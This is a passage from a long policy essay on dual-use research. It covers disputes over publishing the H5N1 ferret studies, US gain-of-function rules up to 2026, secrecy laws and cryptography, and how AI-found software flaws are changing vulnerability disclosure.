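Withholding information can also go wrong. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes scientists who reported a new type of botulinum toxin in 2013 but kept its genetic sequence secret because they believed no existing antitoxin worked against it. The secrecy also restricted who could develop a treatment. When other laboratories received the bacteria, their tests contradicted the claim about antitoxins, which the secrecy had made harder for them to check.

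### Objections to conformity

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that existing institutions often handle the problem. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are designed to catch dangers. He expects the curse to matter most for rare catastrophes, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three categories. His limits on the principle therefore don't weaken it for a project like the robot controller.

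A more damaging objection is that real errors are rarely independent. People who trained at the same universities and read the same test results tend to make the same mistakes. Correlated errors weaken the curse, since five people with identical errors are no more likely to act than one, but they also weaken the remedies. If five parties' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging their estimates goes wrong about 10% of the time instead of 1%. If their errors are identical, every rule in the table goes wrong 16% of the time. And if all five overrate a harmful act by 1 on top of their random errors, a majority vote approves it half the time.

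A comment on the forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* gives the example of a population in which 90% take their opinions from one guru. Their agreement looks like a large majority but reflects only one person's judgement. Deference can create the same problem, and Skipper's *Wise Groups and Humble Persons* examines how a kind of humility towards other people's testimony can spoil a group's collective judgement. Parties should therefore record their own estimates before hearing anyone else's.

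The principle also assumes that the parties share a goal and that a party can prevent the act by holding back. Rival developers may doubt both. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models an AI race in which a developer that believes its system is safer than its rival's becomes more willing to move first as its fear of catastrophe grows. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse too, but it results from distrust, and asking each developer to correct for random error would not remove that distrust.

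Perhaps the most serious objection concerns whistleblowers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the US position in Vietnam was. Most of the officials with access presumably opposed a leak, so an imagined vote among them would have gone against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds the examples of Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman, and argues that prison, lost careers and loyalty to friends already do more than enough to discourage people from acting alone.

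Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included outsiders. The second reply is stronger, but it gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the voters. Another comment on the forum post gets closer to the difficulty by pointing out that the model assumes everyone is trying to serve the common good. Many of the people who could have leaked the papers had taken part in what the papers exposed, so their silence was poor evidence that a leak would do harm.

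An engineer who learns that the ministry is secretly using the robots against its own citizens has no reason to defer to the officials who ordered it. The engineer would be justified in reporting the abuse to a court or a newspaper alone, but that doesn't require publishing the controller's weights. Publishing them would give everyone the capability, so the engineer would still need other people's agreement first.

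## How biology decides on dangerous research

Before a biologist in the United States can get federal money for a dangerous experiment, the biologist's institution, the funding agency and a government review body must all examine the plan. This makes it harder for one person to decide for everyone, but it also gives several parties a chance to block good work. The arrangement grew out of a pause that scientists imposed on themselves in 1974.

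### Asilomar and the Fink report

That year a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied.

In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to end the pause. They agreed that most experiments could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger. Riskier work would need specialised laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. They advised against a few experiments altogether, such as copying genes from highly dangerous pathogens. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical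 research, turned this advice into guidelines that its grant holders had to follow. NIH (2026) has proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy covering all biohazards.

Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can restrain themselves when few laboratories can do the work, the people in them know one another and most depend on the same kind of public funding. The pause was also short, and hardly anyone yet had a product to sell. But the pause was voluntary. Soviet scientists attended the conference while their government was building a secret weapons programme that would use the same techniques. The organisers had left biological weapons off the agenda, so the precautions covered accidents but not deliberate misuse.

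In 2004, a US National Academies committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink published a report on the deliberate misuse of biological research, which introduced the phrase "dual use dilemma". It said that seven kinds of experiment should be reviewed before they began: those that would defeat a vaccine, create resistance to useful drugs, make a microbe more harmful, help it spread, change which species it infects, help it escape detection or make it easier to use as a weapon. The committee wanted universities' existing safety committees to do the first review and a national board to advise the government. The government then set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity.

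The Fink report's list outlasted the system it was written for. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) also lists seven outcomes, and Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, notes that most of them come from the Fink report. The additions include making a population more susceptible to a disease and recreating an eradicated or extinct pathogen, such as smallpox, which survives only in two official stocks. Both lists describe results, so a reviewer must predict what an experiment will do, which is much harder than checking whether a laboratory plans to use a named virus.

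### The bird flu papers of 2011–2012

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it very rarely spread between people. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each made a form of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. The results suggested that H5N1 might become able to cause a human pandemic. NIH had funded both projects. Wain-Hobson (2026), a virologist, complains in *The Fauci factor* that nobody weighed the risks against the benefits before the work began. He is a fierce critic of such research, but the main reviews did start only after the papers had been written.

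Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*. The US government asked the advisory board to read both. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general findings but withhold the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The journals agreed to wait while officials looked for a way to give those details to the scientists and health authorities who needed them.

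Ten days after the board's announcement, the director of NIH and two senior colleagues defended the research in a Washington Post article, *A flu risk worth taking*. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in this kind of work, which they later extended to about a year. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting, most of them flu specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

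The board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions. It voted unanimously to support full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support Fouchier's. Fouchier's revised paper made clear that ferrets infected through the air had not died. Health officials also argued that knowing the mutations would help them watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, and the government had found no workable way to share the details selectively. Board member Michael Osterholm complained afterwards that officials had designed the meeting to produce this result.

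Dutch officials said Fouchier still needed an export licence, because sending the revised paper to *Science*, an American journal, counted as exporting controlled technology under European Union rules. He first said he would send it without a licence, then applied for one under protest. The government granted it in late April, and both papers were in print by the end of June. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that he had needed the licence, but an appeal court set the ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without settling whether he had needed it.

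| Party | Power over the papers |
|---|---|
| US advisory board | Advice only |
| World Health Organization meeting | Advice only |
| US government | Could make requests and cut future funding, but could not forbid publication unless it imposed legal secrecy |
| *Science* and *Nature* | Each could refuse a paper, but the authors could go elsewhere |
| Authors | Could withhold their own paper |
| Dutch government | Could refuse Fouchier a licence and prosecute him if he sent the paper anyway |

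Only the Dutch government claimed a legal veto, under a law not designed for reviewing biology papers. The board's change of mind mattered because others chose to follow its advice. By the time a paper is ready, several people have already seen the details, so a refusal may come too late. These are good reasons to decide at the start of a project, when the funder can still say no.

### The rules from 2012 to 2026

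In March 2012, while the dispute was still going on, the US government adopted a policy requiring federal agencies to review work with certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. In 2014 it gave institutions that receive federal money a similar duty. In 2017 it added departmental review of funding for research likely to create pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) merged these rules and sorted research into two categories. As Virginia Tech's *Research Categories applicable to the U.S. Government Policy for Oversight* explains, potential Category 1 research used a listed agent or toxin and could reasonably be expected to produce a listed outcome. The researcher had to flag it, and the funding agency decided whether it belonged in the category. Category 2 covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential,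 which researchers had altered in ways that made a pandemic more likely. According to COGR, an association of research institutions, NIH-funded work in Category 2 also needed approval from a committee at the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department. The researchers would then have to report to NIH twice a year instead of once.

That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that told the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern" such as China and Iran, and in countries with inadequate oversight, and suspended it elsewhere until a new policy was in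 place. NTI's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* welcomed some of these steps but warned that the order threatened research needed to prepare for pandemics.

The replacement is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. Under the 2024 policy, a departmental committee could approve Category 2 work if it found the case good enough. The new policy bars federal funding for any research that meets its definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, and Wain-Hobson reads this as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. The new policy also drops the list of agents. Research counts as dangerous if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of the seven outcomes and could do serious harm to society. Research that could only *potentially* do such harm may still be funded after a special review.

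Many scientists find that boundary too vague. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, says the policy could be too loose or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute. A footnote makes the boundary harder to find because it directs reviewers to weigh a project's value for medicines and vaccines against its possible harm, so an experiment's benefits may affect whether it counts as dangerous.

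By mid-November 2026 the policy had replaced the old rules, but its approval process was not yet working at NIH. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps suspended projects on hold until the agency sets its own requirements. The policy gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance in one part and 120 days in another, and the 120 days ended on 17 November. Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes*, with entries up to 16 November, listed no such guidance from NIH. The delay does harm, since 虎嗅网 reports that about half of the 40 suspended projects concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

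### Who reviews an experiment

Once the new system is running, a proposal for federal money will pass through these steps:

1. *The investigator*, the scientist who leads the project, decides whether the work is dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and confirms the answer in writing.
2. *The institution* has a review committee of at least five people with relevant expertise. If the investigator flags a risk, the two prepare an initial analysis of risks and benefits before they apply. A named official at the institution certifies that the application is truthful, under penalty of law.
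3. *The funding agency* checks the investigator's answer and looks for risks that the institution missed. It must refuse money for dangerous gain-of-function research. If it is considering a potentially dangerous project, it asks for a full risk assessment and a plan to keep the work from crossing the line.
4. *A single review body for the whole government* examines that plan, normally within 90 days, and makes a recommendation to the agency. Its members will include specialists in security, law enforcement and ethics as well as biologists.
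5. *The agency* decides whether to pay and on what terms. The institution's committee then checks the project at least once a year.

A department head may ask for a faster review during a public health emergency or when the research is critical to national security. Department heads must also judge whether a foreign laboratory meets American safety standards. The White House makes the final decision on each agency's plan for carrying out the policy.

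The government-wide body only makes recommendations, but it may have a veto in practice, which the 2011 advisory board never had. The policy allows funding for a potentially dangerous project "following review and recommendation". Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026) takes this to mean that the body must confirm that the project falls outside the ban. If so, an agency can't fund a project the body rejects, though it can still turn down one the body supports.

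The policy still does not bind journals; it only suggests that editors consider stricter review for potentially dangerous work. The government can get some control over publication through the grant, because the plan agreed with the funder may limit how the researchers share information.

### Managed access to withheld data

In 2012 officials could not find a way to give sensitive details only to the people who needed them. A later case suggests that they could have created one. In October 2025 *Science* published a paper on AI-designed proteins and the screening of DNA orders by a Microsoft-led team that included Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz. The team withheld some data and code, and the journal accepted an arrangement called managed access in place of full publication.

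IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit, holds the withheld material. Researchers who want it must give their name, affiliation and intended use, and biosecurity experts review each request. The material is divided into tiers by hazard, so a person may get one part without the rest. Successful applicants sign an agreement that limits how they use and share it. The authors provided money to keep the service running. IBBIS may later relax the restrictions or hand the material to another trusted organisation.

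Sharing data only with approved recipients makes results easier to check than keeping the data secret. Other laboratories could have tested the claims about the new botulinum toxin of 2013 much sooner if a service had shared its genetic sequence this way. But an approved recipient can still leak a file, and a signed agreement only allows punishment afterwards. The arrangement also depends on authors choosing to withhold the material and the journal agreeing to that. Another team could publish similar data in full elsewhere.

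### Whether the system would work for AI and robots

Biology's oversight system relies mainly on public money, so it can miss privately funded work. A drug company backed the horsepox experiment, for example. According to the 2026 policy, stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States would take a new law. Jones Day (2026) reports that officials have yet to explore how to handle privately funded work.

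Defenders of the policy can reply that most laboratories able to do this research want federal money for something. An institution that accepts any federal money for the life sciences must examine all its life-science research, whoever funds it, and report dangerous privately funded projects every year. An institution that takes no such money doesn't have to follow the policy, but ignoring it may count against a later application for funding. Separate US rules on the most dangerous pathogens and toxins apply regardless of who funds the work.

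This reply is weaker for AI, because a company with rich investors may not need a grant, but it is stronger for a project with both public and private funding. The ministry in the robot case pays half the company's costs, so it could require a review of every controller the company trains, including those the investors paid for. The ministry would keep that power only until sales or new investors could replace its half of the budget.

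Reviewing a proposal can also miss results that nobody foresaw. The Australian scientists who made the lethal mousepox virus were trying to make mice infertile, so a reviewer of their plan might have seen little to worry about. The 2026 policy therefore requires researchers to keep assessing their work. If it may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop at once and tell the institution and the agency within 24 hours. Researchers who fail to recognise and report it can lose federal funding for up to five years.

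Those duties help, but they still rely on researchers to report something that will halt their own project. The government-wide body can audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project raises no concern, but an audit may not reveal what later happened in the laboratory.

AI developers have more trouble predicting results than biologists do, since they learn much of what a model can do by testing it after training. A controller that the robot company trained to assemble hospital beds might also be able to assemble artillery shells, even though the proposal mentioned only the beds. But the company can test a finished controller repeatedly and cheaply before any customer receives it. Reviews of AI should therefore take place at the proposal stage, after training, and after any major change.

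Another reason the 2026 policy is a poor model for reviewing AI is that it exempts purely computational research, even when that research designs new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. Otherwise, the policy covers a design only when someone proposes to make the agent. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the administration chose to monitor AI in biology instead of refusing to fund it.

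The exemption makes sense if turning a design into a pathogen remains difficult. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* summarises an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of a 2025 laboratory trial, in which language models often gave novices wrong advice. But newer models may do better, and skilled scientists need less help than novices. Someone could also take a published design to a laboratory that receives no American money.

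Reviewers may also share the researchers' interests. An institution's committee members may be the investigator's colleagues, and a strict decision could cost their employer a grant. Funders can have a stake too, as the NIH leaders did when they defended research their agency had paid for.

Defenders of expert review can argue that people without expertise would have to take the researchers' word for the risks. Expert reviewers don't always protect their field, either. In 2011, the advisory board's scientists voted unanimously to withhold details of their colleagues' research. The new policy bars committee members from reviewing work where they have a conflict of interest and adds security and ethics specialists at the national level. It encourages institutions to include local residents but doesn't require it, even though residents would be among the first to suffer if a pathogen escaped.

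Adding reviewers with other interests can create the opposite bias, toward stopping good work. Officials may be blamed for an outbreak but rarely for a treatment that nobody developed. If the investigator, the institution, the government-wide body and the agency each independently stopped good projects as often as the parties in the earlier veto example, about half of all good projects would be stopped. That risk is a reason to limit full review to projects that could do very great harm.

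AI has fewer independent experts than biology, because many of the people who understand the most capable models work for the companies that build them and may own shares. In the robot company, both the engineers and the investors would gain from a sale. The ministry is not neutral either, because it wants the robots for itself. A review panel for the controller would need roboticists whom neither owner pays, and they would need access to the finished controller as well as the company's description of it.

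## Keeping a discovery secret or disclosing it

The bird flu dispute was about how much of a finding to publish. The holder of any dual-use capability has to decide separately whether to disclose that the capability exists, how it works and what its use has revealed. The robot company could announce its controller without explaining how it trained the controller. If its robots exposed a dangerous flaw in another maker's safety switches, the company could warn that maker without mentioning the controller.

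*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) classifies the risks of spreading true information partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that can be dangerous even without details, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. An attention hazard comes from pointing people towards something they could already have found. Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote in 1999 that his group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

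News that the controller exists would mainly be an idea hazard, because rivals would learn that the approach works. The training method and an unrepaired flaw in someone else's robots would both be data hazards. But a flaw differs from a training method because the people it endangers can often repair it once they know about it.

### Secrecy that a state imposes on private work

The US Atomic Energy Act makes some information, which it calls restricted data, secret from the moment anyone produces it. This covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the nuclear material in them, and the use of that material to generate energy, except for anything the government has declassified. Lawyers call such information "born secret". No official has to classify it first, and it is secret even if the author has never seen a classified paper. Anyone who passes it on with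 reason to believe it will injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for up to ten years, or for life if they intended either result. The government can also ask a court to forbid publication in advance.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office shows defence agencies patent applications that may affect national security. If an agency concludes that publication would be harmful, the office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret, and it grants no patent while the order lasts. An order runs for up to a year, but the agency can have it renewed indefinitely. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation. An inventor who breaks the order can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years. Around 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years, according to government figures published by the Federation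 of American Scientists.

Neither law covers much AI work. Restricted data is limited to nuclear subjects, and a company that keeps its training method a trade secret never has to apply for a patent. The state can more easily impose secrecy on a mixed project, because the ordinary US classification system covers information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced for it. If the robot company were American, the ministry could require secrecy in the contract that pays half its costs.

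### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the US government used the Atomic Energy Act to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The author, Howard Morland, had little scientific training and no access to classified papers. He worked out the design from encyclopaedias, published reports, interviews and visits to weapons plants. When the magazine asked the Department of Energy to check the article, officials replied that it contained restricted data. The editors refused to remove the material, and the government sued.

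Judge Robert Warren forbade publication in March while the case continued. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might save a medium-sized country some work. He considered wrongly allowing publication, which might contribute to a nuclear war, a worse mistake than wrongly restricting the magazine's free speech.

The case ended within six months. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found detailed reports on hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of a Los Alamos library, because officials had declassified them by mistake. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, described much the same design in a letter to a senator. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter on 16 September, and the government dropped the case the next day. No higher court decided whether Congress may make a private citizen's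 ideas secret from the moment he or she has them.

The lawsuit also spread the information it was meant to contain, because suing confirmed that Morland had got the design broadly right. Readers would otherwise have had reason to doubt an amateur's article. But nobody has shown that the article helped any country to build a bomb. Knowing the principle is a small part of building one, and the material is hard to make. The judge may therefore have overestimated the danger, but suing would have confirmed the design even if he had been right.

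### The cryptography disputes

From 1977 to 1981 the US government tried to restrain private research on cryptography, the design of codes. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had previously had the field almost to itself. In July 1977 an NSA employee, who said he was writing as a private citizen, warned a professional society that a forthcoming conference might break arms export rules. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology delayed sending out copies of a new coding method. Martin Hellman of Stanford, on legal advice, presented his students' papers himself to spare them the risk.

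In 1978 the Patent Office issued secrecy orders on a coding device by George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and a voice scrambler by a group of inventors in Seattle. Davida and his university protested in public, and the government lifted his order within about two months and the other later that year. The Invention Secrecy Act clearly authorized both orders, but imposing one on a university professor proved politically damaging.

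The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for an agreement. In 1981, a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send their cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes and explain why, but the authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he thought even voluntary review was an unjustified restraint on research.

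Voluntary review works well when the agency knows what harm a paper might do and the researcher doesn't. It works less well when the agency can't give its reasons without revealing another secret, and it can't keep a result secret if someone abroad is about to publish it.

Keeping a discovery secret may achieve little if others can make it independently, as happened with Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked there, proposed what became known as public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. GCHQ kept both secret, but Hellman and Whitfield Diffie published the idea in 1976, and the MIT researchers published essentially Cocks's method the following year. GCHQ's secrecy had kept the method from the public for about four years. Cocks got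 no public credit for another twenty, until GCHQ disclosed the work in 1997.

### How the US government decides whether to report a software flaw

A government may also keep its own discovery secret. If the NSA finds a flaw in a widely used program, it can use the flaw to break into foreign computers until someone fixes it, but American hospitals and banks that run the program also remain exposed. The US government decides whether to disclose such flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017.

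An agency that discovers or acquires a new flaw that isn't publicly known must submit it to a secretariat at the NSA, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day, and they have five business days to agree or object. If their specialists can't settle the matter, it goes to the Equities Review Board, which meets monthly. The board's members come from the departments of Defense, State, Treasury, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy and Commerce, and from the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the White House budget office.

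The members consider how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do with it, and whether users would install a fix. They weigh this against how useful the flaw is for intelligence, policing and military operations, and whether there is another way to get the same results. They also consider how the decision would affect relations with companies and other countries. If they can't agree, they vote. An agency that disputes the result can take it to the National Security Council, so the White House makes the final decision. When the government decides to disclose a flaw, it aims to tell the maker within seven business days. Once a year, it reviews the flaws it has kept secret.

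The process does not cover every flaw. Flaws that government researchers already plan to disclose quickly can skip the board. More importantly, a confidentiality agreement with a foreign government or a company may prevent the government from disclosing a flaw. In 2016, before the charter, the FBI paid an outside firm to open an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. It then said it couldn't submit the method for review because it had not bought the technical details. An agency can therefore avoid the board by paying a firm to get into a device without buying the details of how the firm does it.

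Giving the Commerce and Treasury departments votes is better than letting the NSA decide alone. But software makers and foreign users are not represented, and the public can barely judge the results. An unclassified report for 2023 gave the number of flaws disclosed (39, ten of which had come up in earlier years) but not the number kept secret.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA tool for breaking into computers through a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the agency had used the tool for more than five years, and former employees told the paper it had produced an extraordinary amount of intelligence. The agency warned Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen the tool. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. A group called the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to lock more than 200,000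 computers in about 150 countries. The attack disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The NotPetya attack in June also used EternalBlue, and the White House later estimated that NotPetya caused about $10 billion in damage.

The agency's defenders can point out that the patch had been available for two months when WannaCry struck, so many victims were hurt because they were slow to update. If the agency had disclosed the flaw earlier, it would have lost years of intelligence that may have saved lives. But hospitals would have had years to update, and the later attackers would have needed another way in.

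The 2017 charter might not have changed the outcome. A flaw in nearly every Windows computer is very useful to an intelligence agency, but its reach also makes it very harmful if the agency loses control of it. Wide reach therefore strengthens the case for secrecy as well as the case for disclosure. The charter sets no deadline for disclosing a flaw. Its criteria include how likely others are to discover the flaw or learn of it, but an agency may find it hard to admit to the board that its own security is poor.

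Using the tool also risked letting others copy it. Symantec, a security company, reported in 2019 that hackers linked to China had been using versions of NSA tools since March 2016, a year before the leak. Symantec thought they might have copied the tools after observing an attack. A board deciding whether to keep a flaw secret should therefore consider theft and copying as well as independent discovery, and assume that the risk grows each year.

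### How long to wait before publishing

Private researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker first. According to the *CVD Guide* from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates such reports, the settled practice for ordinary computers is to give the maker some time to fix the flaw before disclosing it more widely. CERT/CC normally allows 45 days, and Google's Project Zero team normally allows 90.

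*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models how long a software flaw should be kept secret before it is published. In the model, a public body sets the publication date and the software's maker then decides when to release a patch. The maker pays the full cost of hurrying but bears only part of its users' losses, so it tends to patch later than would be best overall. A publication date puts pressure on the maker because attacks increase once the flaw is public. But if the date comes before the maker is willing to release a patch, users are left exposed to those attacks without one.

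A simplified example with invented numbers shows both effects. Suppose a patch that takes t days costs the maker 900/t. Users lose 1 a day while the flaw is secret, because a few attackers may know of it, and 2 a day once it is public but unpatched. The maker bears a quarter of those losses. The total cost is lowest, at 60, if the flaw stays secret until it is patched on day 30, but the maker won't choose that date.

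| Publication date | Day the maker releases a patch | Total cost to maker and users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 75 |
| Day 45 | 45 | 65 |
| Day 42 | 42 | 64 |
| Day 30 | 42 | 76 |

The day-30 deadline is worse than no deadline, because the maker still takes until day 42 to release a patch and attackers have the details for the last 12 days. In practice nobody knows these costs, so the model is more useful for explaining why a deadline helps than for setting one. A later empirical study by Arora and other colleagues found that publication made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

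The value of waiting also depends on how often other people find the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied more than 200 exploits (methods of using a flaw) for flaws unknown to the software's makers. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before the flaw became public. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in a stockpile. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, studied more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in browsers and phone software, and estimated that 15% to 20% were rediscovered within a year.

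The difference matters a lot to an agency deciding whether to keep a flaw secret. If the yearly rate stayed constant, the chance that nobody else would find the flaw within five years would be about 75% at RAND's rate, but only 33% to 44% at the higher rates. RAND's figure also understates the danger, because it doesn't count enemies who find a flaw and use it quietly. Both studies predate AI-driven discovery, so governments can't use either to predict how long a flaw will stay secret now.

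### When a model finds flaws faster than people can repair them

In the example, secrecy protects users because they lose 1 a day instead of 2. If attackers can easily find the flaw themselves, users lose 2 a day from the start. Publishing the flaw then adds no danger and lets users disconnect a machine or switch off the faulty feature while they wait for a patch.

Some programmers think that flaws found with AI can already no longer be kept secret. Under the Linux kernel's *Security bugs* rules, anyone who used AI to find a flaw in Linux must treat it as public, because several researchers tend to report the same flaw at once, often on the same day. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called these flaws "pretty much by definition not secret" (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*). People who report flaws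 to a private list can't see what others have already reported, so the maintainers spend their time sorting duplicates. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) describes similar views among people who maintain the servers that look up internet addresses.

These reports come from overloaded volunteers, and there is no published rate to compare with RAND's. There is still good reason to believe them, because thousands of people can now run the same few models on the same code, so their discoveries are far from independent. The people in RAND's study had different skills and methods.

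Researchers at the security firm Forescout built a system around Anthropic's Claude models to search for security flaws, and ran it on ten pieces of networking software used in medical devices, industrial equipment and other products. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices with no vendor left to patch* (2026) reports that the system rediscovered 33 of 82 known flaws and found 66 new ones, for at most about $2,300 in model costs. The analysis took about 10 hours, and checking the results took about 80. An earlier investigation, which covered a somewhat different set of software, took about nine months of manual work.

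The comparison leaves out the time spent building the system, and the system's scanning rules drew on what the researchers had learned from earlier flaws. Its 40% rediscovery rate comes from a single search, so it can't be compared with a yearly rate. The system was best at finding memory errors and worse at finding mistakes in a program's logic or design. A holder may therefore be able to keep some kinds of flaw secret for years, while others have become too easy to find for that.

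The developers of Bitcoin Core, the main software for running the Bitcoin network, now make that distinction. Under the earlier policy in Bitcoin Core's *Security Advisories*, they kept the details of medium- and high-severity flaws secret for about a year after releasing a major version with the fix, to give people time to update. The Block's *Bitcoin Core quietly patched high severity memory bug months before public disclosure* (2026) describes a flaw that a researcher reported privately in November 2024. Four days later, a developer had a fix ready and had given it a title about error logging so that attackers wouldn't notice it. The public learned of the flaw only in 2026.

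In October 2026 Bitcoin's developers added a category for flaws that someone could find with minimal effort, for example by asking a language model a simple question. They will patch these urgently and publish the details at the same time. Other medium- and high-severity flaws stay secret as before, according to iProUP's *Bitcoin cambia sus reglas de seguridad a causa de la IA* (2026). This seems a better rule than treating every AI-found flaw as public, because the maintainers can test whether widely available models find a flaw before deciding how to handle it. A flaw that only a restricted model can find may stay secret until other AI developers build models that can find it too.

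Finding flaws quickly is of little use if nobody fixes them. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives security researchers access to its strongest models, and by early November 2026 the company's public ledger listed 7,349 findings. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that 1,654 of them were duplicates and only 217 were marked as fixed. Anthropic said in October that it did not have enough people to check what its models found. False reports also take time that maintainers need for real ones. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports and found that 19 of the first 34 he examined were not vulnerabilities.

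A deadline can't make a volunteer work faster if they already have more reports than they have time to handle. If finders published every flaw after 45 days, whether or not it had been fixed, they would recreate the situation in the day-30 row of the table on a large scale. They could instead check each report, send those about the most dangerous flaws first and include a proposed repair. Some devices will never get a patch because the maker has gone out of business or ended support. Publishing a flaw in these devices gives attackers a permanent opening, but it is also the only way to tell owners to disconnect or replace them.

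### The AI cybersecurity clearinghouse

The US government has set up a body to deal with this backlog. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gives the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with willing companies, and it also creates a voluntary scheme for testing models before release. The clearinghouse is supposed to keep participants from scanning the same software twice, check the flaws they find, and decide which to repair first.

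The White House's AI cybersecurity clearinghouse opened on 14 July, 12 days late, under the name Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) said the clearinghouse had already begun to collect and prioritise security flaws. According to Gold's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026), a senior official said a team of industry and government engineers would fix them, but the White House would not name the companies involved. Gold Eagle can coordinate repairs but cannot order them (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026).

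In August the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to run Gold Eagle, announced software to check reports and remove duplicates. Suitable reports then open a case in VINCE, the existing system that CERT/CC operates, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). By 3 September, the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) treated Gold Eagle as a working option for companies. Gold Eagle is therefore accepting reports, but it is not known whether it gets flaws repaired any faster.

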